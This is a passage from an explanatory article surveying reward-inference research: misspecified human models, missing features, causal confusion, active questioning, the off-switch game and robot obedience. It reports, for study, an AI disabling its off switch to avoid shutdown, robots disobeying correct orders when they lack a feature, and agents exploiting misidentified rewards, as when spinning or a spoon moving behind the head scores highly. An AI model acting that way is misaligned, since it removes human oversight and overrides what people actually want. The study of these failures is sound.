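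The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the owner discounts at 0.9 and the robot assumes 0.91. The robot finds a reward that explains the owner's behaviour, but adding a potential of 1,000 in the hall gives a reward that explains it equally well, because at 0.91 the gain on entering the hall and the loss on leaving it cancel. At the owner's 0.9, each pass through the hall earns a net 10 points, or loses 10 if the potential is −1,000.

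The robot can't tell these versions apart. With large enough potentials, the gain or loss from the hall outweighs everything else, and the two versions rank policies in nearly opposite orders. At least one of them must therefore be far from the true reward, and the robot could learn that one because the data don't rule it out. A wrong belief about the environment, such as slightly wrong odds for the flap in the laundry chute, has the same effect through redistribution over next states.

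These are again worst cases, and a sensible prior would make such huge rewards unlikely. But the starting error is realistic because, as Skalse and Abate point out, estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. They also note that limiting the possible rewards could remove the problem. For instance, if only one particular step in the environment can earn reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. Such a limit helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

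Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose chocolate is worth 0.004 points more than vanilla to a person with β = 1, who therefore chooses it 50.1% of the time. A robot that estimates 49.9% will conclude that the person prefers vanilla. On the scale from 0 to 1 this is the largest possible error, since the inferred and true rewards rank the flavours in opposite orders. But the person loses only 0.004 points if the robot serves the wrong flavour, so the theorem is less worrying in practice than the one about discounting.

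### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represent the reward as a list of numbers, θ, and measure the robot's error as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measure the error in the human model by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right, and it grows as the model gives lower probabilities to things the person often does.

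The first result is negative. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The robot sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But perhaps θ is near 0 and the person hugely overvalues numbers very close to 1. This range is so narrow that the quirk barely affects the person's overall behaviour. The KL divergence between the robot's model and that behaviour is therefore tiny, but the robot's inference about θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

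Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any set of demonstrations and any human model, as long as actions vary continuously. The squared error can exceed half its largest possible value, however small the KL divergence is required to be. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the robot happened to see.

Their positive result rules out these contrived cases:

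average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the left is over the demonstrations the person might give, and the one on the right is over the situations the person encounters. If a better model reduces the KL divergence to a quarter of its value, the limit on the squared error falls by the same factor, so the limit on the typical distance between the inferred and true θ falls by half.

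The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For any action, the logarithm of its probability must form a single peak as θ varies, and c measures how sharply the curve bends. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch.

This seemingly harmless assumption fails in a simple example the paper gives on a three-by-three grid. Moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the probability of moving up has two peaks as θ varies. The theorem also assumes that a single value of θ fits the data best, so it does not cover any of the ambiguity that remains even when the human model is correct.

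Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, but it is very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is about 8.9. If a person always took the same action and the model chose at random among all four, the KL divergence would be only about 1.4. The limit implies that the divergence must disappear as the discount factor approaches the correct value, but it is too loose to be useful for an error of 0.01.

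### Tests in grid worlds and a landing game

The experiments are more informative about ordinary errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer square worth 1. There was lava on the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The robot had to infer the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly overconfident that moves would go in the intended direction, or increasingly short-sighted, while the robot still assumed the person had neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

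They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from the player's behaviour. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and others were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more of this imitated human play the experimenters mixed into a model of near-perfect play, the more accurate the inferred position of the pad became.

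This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The "real" behaviour was one program's imitation of ten people's pooled games, and each improved model mixed in more of that program. In practice, researchers improving a human model don't have the true behaviour to mix in, and they may correct one bias while making another worse.

### Why the two conclusions differ

The theorems are compatible. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the robot inferred only one number. A wrong discount factor could distort that number, but the robot couldn't infer a potential of 1,000 in the hall because no candidate reward contained one. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those that a small modelling error makes disastrous. They also require a guarantee for every true reward, while Hong and colleagues' limit applies to an average over demonstrations.

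The two groups also measure errors in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use a distance between rewards. If the robot doubles every reward, this distance may be large, although the best policies are the same. A very small reward and its negative are close together, although they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that the distance doesn't show whether a learned reward is safe to maximise. They also object that the best-fitting reward is rarely unique, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

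Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically wrong inferences. Their results are somewhat reassuring for a designer who knows all of the reward function except one or two numbers. Skalse and Abate's analysis is more relevant to a robot that starts with very little knowledge of what a person wants.

### Options the person never considered

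A model of human behaviour includes a set of options as well as a rule for choosing among them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

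The robot may even learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes walking on rugs, so that each rug cell is worth −2 points to them. They know two equally long routes to the door, one crossing three rug cells and the other crossing four, and they take the first. The robot doesn't know about the four-cell route, but it knows an equally long route with no rug. It starts by treating −2 and +2 as equally likely values for each rug cell.

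With β = 1 and the correct pair of routes, the robot would become 88% sure that the person dislikes rugs. With the wrong pair, it becomes more than 99% sure that the person likes them, because the route the person chose was the best one available to them but the worst of those the robot considered.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in simulated grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The table compares each robot with one that knew the correct options. A positive number is a loss, and "best route" means the best one in either set.

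| Robot's set compared with the person's | Did the person have the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every group, so the typical error did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few runs with large losses, the largest being 24.7 points. Each average is based on only 24 runs, so the exact figures mean little, but the last kind of error is the only one that can lead the person to choose the worst of the robot's options.

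The first two averages cancel because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's turns any loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. Freedman and colleagues drew their sets at random, but with real errors one arrangement can be more likely than the other. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's model of the person also included routes that stopped elsewhere. That mistake alone caused a loss of 0.67 points.

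Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, since that makes the worst kind of error less likely. A large set doesn't make the robot safe, because the robot in the peanut example had a set that was too large. But if a person does something outside the robot's set, the robot can easily tell that its model is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour.

### Biases that help, and biases learned from data

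Hong and colleagues cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a robot can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows what kind of irrationality the person has.

For example, suppose someone can stop now for 1 point or walk four steps to a goal worth either 3 or 5. A patient person with a discount factor of 0.98 walks on in both cases, so the robot can't tell which value is right. For a short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.7, a goal worth 3 is worth only 0.72 now, and a goal worth 5 is worth 1.20. This person walks on only if the goal is worth 5, so the robot can infer its value from what they do. But if the robot assumes that the short-sighted person is patient and sees them stop, it will infer that the goal is worth less than about 1.08 points, when it is worth 3.

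Ideally the robot would learn a person's biases instead of relying on a programmer to list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do this with demonstrations from many similar tasks. They concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that it is difficult without prior knowledge, as the ice cream example would suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an early version of the work, which supplied this knowledge in two ways. It either started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour, or learned the planner from examples in which the reward was already known.

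Known rewards can rule out the possibility that a person is self-defeating. If the robot knows that someone hates burnt toast and sees them avoid it, then that person evidently doesn't seek out what they hate. To draw the same conclusion about ice cream, the robot has to assume that the person chooses desserts the way they choose breakfast. This is also a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than perfect rationality.

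### People who are still learning

A bias may also fade with time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a considered preference will overestimate how much they like the genres they were only trying out.

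Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a learner who sees the reward from each choice and a robot that sees only the choices. They first assume that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The robot can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. In a simple repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the robot's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

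A viewer who picks thrillers from the first day may enjoy only thrillers, or may enjoy every genre equally. Both would be making the best choice every time, so the robot can't work out how much the viewer would mind watching a comedy.

The robot can learn more if the viewer makes Boltzmann errors and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. In that case, it can count how often the viewer picks each genre and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose β = 1, and a thriller is really worth 1 point more than a comedy. The viewer picks between them at random for the first 100 evenings, then chooses thrillers 73% of the time. The robot's estimate of the difference is about 0.89 points after 1,000 evenings and about 0.99 after 10,000, because the early random choices make up a shrinking share of the count.

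Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the robot's average error shrinks in this way both for simple repeated choices and for tasks with many states. The proofs assume that β is known, and they count the error in a state only after the learner has tried every action there. The researchers haven't tested the method on data, and they acknowledge that real people are unlikely to have the accurate estimates that the Boltzmann model eventually requires.

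## When the robot has no concept for what the person cares about

A robot with a perfect model of its owner's behaviour can still misjudge what the owner wants if none of its candidate rewards includes the right feature. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee across a desk, and its candidate rewards have weights for only two features, the height of the cup and the effort of the movement. The owner sees the cup heading over a laptop and pushes the arm to the side. The push isn't perfectly level, so it also lowers the arm by 2 cm.

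The robot treats the push as a choice of the bent trajectory over the original one, but it has no feature for distance from the laptop. Leaving effort aside, it can register only the change in height. Suppose it initially considers the owner equally likely to value each centimetre of lowering at +1 point or −1 point. With β = 1, the probability of pushing the arm rather than leaving it alone is 0.88 for an owner who likes low movements and 0.12 for one who dislikes them. One push therefore makes the robot 88% sure that the owner likes low movements, and three such pushes make it 99.8% sure. On the next trip, it may carry the coffee just above the keyboard.

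Since Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, the robot needs a separate measure of how well its best candidate explains what the person did.

### Detecting that no candidate fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β as this measure. Instead of assuming a value, the robot infers β together with the weights w:

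P(w, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w, β) × P(w, β)

The best-fitting β is high if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and low if the behaviour looks like a poor choice under every set. When β is low, the robot learns little about the weights from the behaviour, so it is less likely to learn the wrong ones. The method fixes the overall size of the weights because a change in β can cancel a change in the scale of the reward.

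This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, the robot instead compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (size of push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much weight the person gives to effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1. An owner who wants the cup lower pushes 4 units down and 1 unit sideways, for a squared size of 16 + 1 = 17. Pushing 4 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 16. The difference is 1, so the estimate is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. An owner protecting the laptop pushes 1 unit down and 4 units sideways. The squared size is again 17, but most of this push does not affect the height. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much,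 with a squared size of 1. The difference is 16, so the estimate is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06.

To find out which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot uses these records to work out the probability p that its known features explain a new push, and it learns in proportion:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features after the push − features before it)

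The step size α sets how fast the robot learns. When p is 1, this is the ordinary update for corrections. When p is close to 0, the robot leaves its weights almost unchanged.

### Tests with a robot arm

In the first test, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot knew three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people had to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance and assigned a low β to every candidate.

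Another 12 people each corrected one aspect of the robot's movement. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if there were no real effect).

The main user study, again with 12 people, compared this method with one that learned fully from every push. The robot either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the feature that people had to correct. In those tasks, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001) and its weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot did have the feature, the methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly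 higher for doing the task as they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn about the laptop.

### What a low β leaves open

A low β may mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the human model is wrong in some other way. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a missing feature from a faulty human model. In one test they asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The best trajectory under the robot's feature drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so individual demonstrations looked like mistakes. The robot identified the right weights only after combining all 12 demonstrations. Recording the direction of each push, which β doesn't capture, might help, since a clumsy person's errors should vary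 from push to push, while an owner protecting a laptop keeps pushing the robot away from it.

The opposite error is more dangerous because the robot gets no warning. From a different starting position, some of the paths people used to keep the cup away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The more features a robot has, the more likely some combination of them will fit the person's behavior by accident, and only more varied evidence can expose the mistake.

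### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that it is missing a feature, the owner can teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) introduces a form of input for this called a feature trace. The owner places the robot's arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A neural network trained on several traces in different directions learns a function φ that gives every position a value between 0 and 1.

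The network learns from pairs of positions. φ should fall along each trace, so an earlier position should rank above a later one. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with φ in place of the reward, which allows for some pairs being out of order because the person's hand was unsteady. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. Additional pairs train the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with an initial weight of 0 and updates that weight using the push it couldn't explain.

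Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one unknown feature each, feature traces led to more accurate rewards at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations were longer. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else. It also seldom passes through the worst places, whereas a trace starts in one, directly above the laptop.

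Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with 10 traces for each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home has to work out which feature it is missing, and may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

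*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, then shows how to combine them. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes another way to isolate a feature. The person moves an object while the robot's path stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction, whereas a push changes many features at once.

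### Learning features that only accompany what matters

An engineer could avoid listing features by giving a neural network everything the robot can observe. The network can then represent the distance to the laptop, but it can also come to rely on anything that happens to accompany good behaviour in the training data. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, a program with access to the true reward made 52,326 comparisons. A network learned a reward from them, and an agent then learned to maximise that reward.

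| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failed behaviour higher scores than the successful behaviour, so the training algorithm wasn't at fault. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun, which scored 45.0 on average under the learned reward, while an agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced far higher speeds than any in that data.

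In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a low value for the spoon's position relative to the mouth, when it should have rewarded a short distance. The position is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. Almost all the training examples approached from the front, where a lower value meant the spoon was closer. The comparisons included too few positions behind the head to correct the reward, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

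Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the reaching task but not on feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. Mistakes in the answers made the results worse, even when accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Boltzmann errors can be informative when data is unlimited, but here they mainly made the network more likely to learn the wrong thing.

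A missing feature can lead to causal confusion. In another feeding test, the agent succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe everything relevant. When the network couldn't observe the food, it relied on irrelevant joint movements instead, and success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. In the scratching task, more data and a larger network didn't help, but performance rose sharply once the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for whether a scratch had occurred.

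These experiments show that high accuracy on comparisons is poor evidence that a reward is safe to maximise. The answers were all simulated, so the experiments don't measure how often human feedback leads to such failures. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), reward models for language models have the same problem, since they can learn to reward the length or style of a response.

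### Language models as a source of features

People can also say what matters to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that collecting a reason with each comparison significantly reduces causal confusion. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses what people say to clarify their imprecise corrections. If a driver's correction to a car's speed also shifts the car sideways, the driver can tell the system which change they intended.

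Language models add general knowledge about which features people tend to care about. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) describes a system that alternates between using a language model to propose features that could explain the demonstrations and using inverse reinforcement learning to find their weights. The system can detect that a feature is missing and define it without human help.

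*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) tests how well a language model can guess what a person means. A robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The owner demonstrates a path and says only "Stay away". The language model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model should complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". The model then marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant.

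Hwang and colleagues add random noise to each number the model marked irrelevant and penalise the reward network if its output changes. This discourages the network from using that number, but strong evidence from the demonstrations can override the penalty. Setting the marked numbers to zero would be simpler, but if the model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot would again have no way to represent what its owner cares about.

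With vague instructions, the language model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, so it misunderstood the person in nearly a quarter of cases. It offered an average of only 1.12 suggestions per instruction, which means that it usually committed to a single guess. It also made mistakes about which numbers were relevant:

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
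|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Completed by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Completing the instructions removed many false positives. It may also have caused the model to miss a few more of the relevant numbers, though that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant.

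Setting the supposedly irrelevant numbers to zero produced poor rewards because of the language model's mistakes. The penalty method worked much better despite such mistakes. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that gave the network the instruction without any marks. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, it reduced regret by 44.8% compared with that method. Perfect marks would have reduced regret by 59.4%, so the language model's mistakes made regret about a third higher.

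The results for vague instructions somewhat overstate how well the method works. Hwang and colleagues ran the language model five times and trained the reward networks on the instructions from the most accurate run. A robot in someone's home couldn't tell which run that was. The test was also easy, since each vague instruction concerned only one of three objects. But the study used GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may guess better.

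Later systems let language models change more of the robot's reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a person saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system adds the laptop as a feature, extends the feature to all electronics, and removes a bowl that it classifies as irrelevant. The person probably wants coffee kept off a phone too, but didn't mention phones, and removing the bowl could leave the reward without a feature the person cares about. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed list of features with an open-ended set of possible goals, written in ordinary language so that people can read which goals the agent has inferred.

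### Indifference or inattention

Even if the robot has the right feature, demonstrations may not show whether the person cares about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they couldn't attend to everything at once. To represent this, the researchers give each feature its own β:

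P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Only the product of β and w affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) acts just like one who isn't paying attention to it (β = 0).

A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, so that the robot doesn't ask about every object on a table. Among the remaining features, the robot looks for those that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person what it is unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

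*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up study, replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask the person to make comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that the features the language model rejected have weights near zero. In simulations, the robot's behaviour after five questions was on average 13.0% better than with a standard method of choosing questions. But when the robot wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded sound evidence and performed worse until the person's answers replaced that evidence.

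## Asking, deferring and being switched off

A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants can ask a question, wait for approval before it acts, or let the owner switch it off. All of these have drawbacks. A question takes up the owner's time, and an owner may answer wrongly or stop a robot that was doing well. Whether the robot should do any of them depends on how unsure it is and how far it can rely on the owner's judgement.

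### Choosing a question

The standard measure of a question is its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer the robot can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. The first term is the robot's current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the true reward r, averaged over the candidate rewards. This remaining uncertainty comes from the person's inconsistency.

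In the earlier example, one route crosses three rug cells and the other is a detour that is two steps longer. The penalty for each rug cell is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and β = 1. If the robot asks the owner to choose between these routes, the first term is 0.99 bits and the second is 0.33, so the gain is 0.66 bits. If it asks about two equally long routes that both avoid the rug, even a robot that knew the penalty couldn't predict the answer, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0.

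To decide whether a question justifies taking the owner's time, the robot has to estimate the question's value in points. Without asking, it expects −3 from crossing the rug and −2 from the detour, so it takes the detour. If it asks about the two routes and follows the answer, it expects about −1.16. Asking therefore gains about 0.84 points per trip, and the robot should ask if the owner would lose less than that from the interruption. If the robot will make the trip ten times, the same question gains ten times as much.

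A question can provide many bits without earning the robot any more points. Suppose the robot knows that the penalty is either 2 or 4, and asks whether the owner would rather it crossed the rug or walked nine extra steps. Owners with a penalty of 2 usually say "cross" and those with a penalty of 4 usually say "walk", so the gain is 0.72 bits, more than before. But the real detour is only two steps longer, and the robot should take it in either case. The question wastes the owner's time unless the robot will also work somewhere with a longer detour. Many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so a robot that chooses questions only by how many bits they provide can ask many of this kind, when it should ask about differences that could change what it does.

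### Questions about rewards and neglected features

*Active Inverse Reward Design* turns reward design into a series of questions. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that books flights. In training, the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can't reveal the omission, because it learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight is best. In the new method, Alice chooses between two reward functions, one of which would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

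Small sets of options are useful because they make the designer compare behaviours that aren't the best available. A perfectly consistent designer who chooses once from five reward functions can give only five answers. She can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings she holds by comparing the functions in pairs. Small sets also make the inference take little computation, since the normalising constant covers only the few rewards on offer.

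The experiments used simulated designers and two tasks. One task was choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features, and the other was moving around a grid towards some objects and away from others. Having the designer choose once from the full set of rewards gave better results at first, but repeated choices from small sets, even random ones, led to better behaviour in new environments after as few as five questions. Choosing the small sets by information gain improved the results substantially. In another version, the designer set the weight of a single feature while the program fixed the other weights at informative values.

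No people took part, and a real designer might struggle to choose between two reward functions that both produce bad behaviour. As with ordinary inverse reward design, the questions can't reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment.

People may find it easier to compare robot movements. Merker and colleagues targeted their questions at features that a person neglected while demonstrating a task, which helped most when the robot could ask only a few questions. The largest advantage over the standard method was 30.8%, after four questions. In that task, a robot arm carried a kitchen utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and the direction it pointed. After ten questions, the advantage averaged 11.3% across all the tasks.

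The robot can also name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people, each participant answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the targeted questions and with or without the explanations. The targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them itself.

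In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of explanations that concentrated on that feature peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed what the person wanted from the feature but not how to balance it against the others, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise it. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

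### The off-switch game

A robot that is sure its fixed reward function is correct has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the reward removes this incentive.

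In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U points to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch and going ahead. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

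Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot defers to a person who judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Deferring is worth 6 more because the person prevents the loss of 20 in 30% of cases.

Now suppose the judge errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e:

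value of deferring = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Acting at once is better when 7 − 13e is less than 1, which happens once e exceeds about 0.46. The robot tolerates the most errors when acting and switching off look equally good to it, which here means a probability of about 0.67 that the action is good. As that probability rises further, the robot tolerates fewer and fewer errors:

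| Probability that the action is good | Best value without deferring | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (switching off) | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and loses something if the judge ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

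Deferring helps only if the person's decision depends on U. If the person decided by tossing a coin, or if lightning could switch the robot off, waiting would only risk losing a good action. In the example, a coin toss means e = 0.5, which makes deferring worth 0.5, less than acting at once.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational judge with β = 0.1 would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but allow the disastrous one only 12% of the time, which makes deferring worth about 4.4. With β = 0.01, the judge chooses almost at random, and the value of deferring falls to 0.97, slightly less than the value of acting at once.

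When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope is how much the probability that the person allows the action rises with each extra point of U. Deferring therefore becomes more attractive when the robot is less sure and when the person's decision depends more strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

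Making the robot as uncertain as possible can't solve the problem, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less certain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates U from a person's earlier signals. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it remains uncertain. This holds for several models of human error, including some in which outcomes have kinds of value that can't be put on one scale.

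### When obedience costs value

A robot could be built to always obey, instead of deferring because it is uncertain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a robot can serve a person less well than one that infers what the person wants. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot uses the orders to infer the person's reward. It then takes the action that looks best, which may not be the one ordered.

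If the robot's models are correct, it does better on average than one that always obeys, or equally well if its owner never makes a mistake. It obeys less as it learns. If the owner gives the best order 80% of the time, the robot will eventually obey about 80% of orders and correct the rest. The robot learns more slowly from a more error-prone owner but eventually has more mistakes to correct.

The result reverses when the robot lacks a feature the person cares about. The robot arm described earlier had no feature for distance from a laptop. If its owner orders it to carry coffee around the laptop, the longer path looks like wasted effort under every candidate reward, so the robot disobeys even the first order. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed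 to but eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few.

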